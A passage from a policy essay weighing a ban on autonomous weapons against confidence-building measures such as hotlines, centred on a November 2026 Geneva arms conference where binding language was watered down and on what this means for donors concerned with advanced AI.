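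However, these doubts count more against some measures than others. A secret programme could undermine a ban for years before anyone noticed. A hotline needs no inspectors, because a government finds out at once if nobody answers. It also takes only two willing governments, whereas a ban on cheap drones must cover many countries to work. These differences are the best argument for starting with confidence-building measures such as hotlines, and the argument holds even if a ban that everyone obeyed would do more good.

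### The Geneva decision

A Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tested the treaty route in November 2026. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, at the start of the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.

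The text became weaker as the talks continued into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

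States then agreed that a group of government experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

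The conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the drafters should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged states to take the issue to another forum.

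Tegmark's description is a little harsh, because states have at least agreed to draft a text. But the drafting also requires consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block binding rules. This supports Ruhl's judgement that a ban is not the easiest goal, but it does not show that confidence-building would succeed, because that would also require cooperation from the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva.

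Supporters of a ban could now try to agree on a treaty without the states that oppose it. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Such a treaty could reduce the risk on the mass-killing pathway by discouraging smaller states from buying drones that hunt people and making it harder for a government to acquire them for use against its own population. But it would not bind the United States or Russia. Most of the larger, more speculative share of the ban's value would also be lost, because governments would get no practice at the hardest part of controlling advanced AI, which is getting rival powers to accept the same limits.

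The experts also have until the end of 2028 to finish their draft, and states would then have to adopt it and bring it into force. If advanced AI arrives before 2028, as some have forecast, any lessons from this precedent would come too late for the first systems. The hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis took only months, so a similar agreement between Washington and Beijing could be ready much sooner. A donor who expects advanced AI within two or three years therefore has a stronger reason to support confidence-building now than one who expects it in the 2040s and can wait for a treaty.
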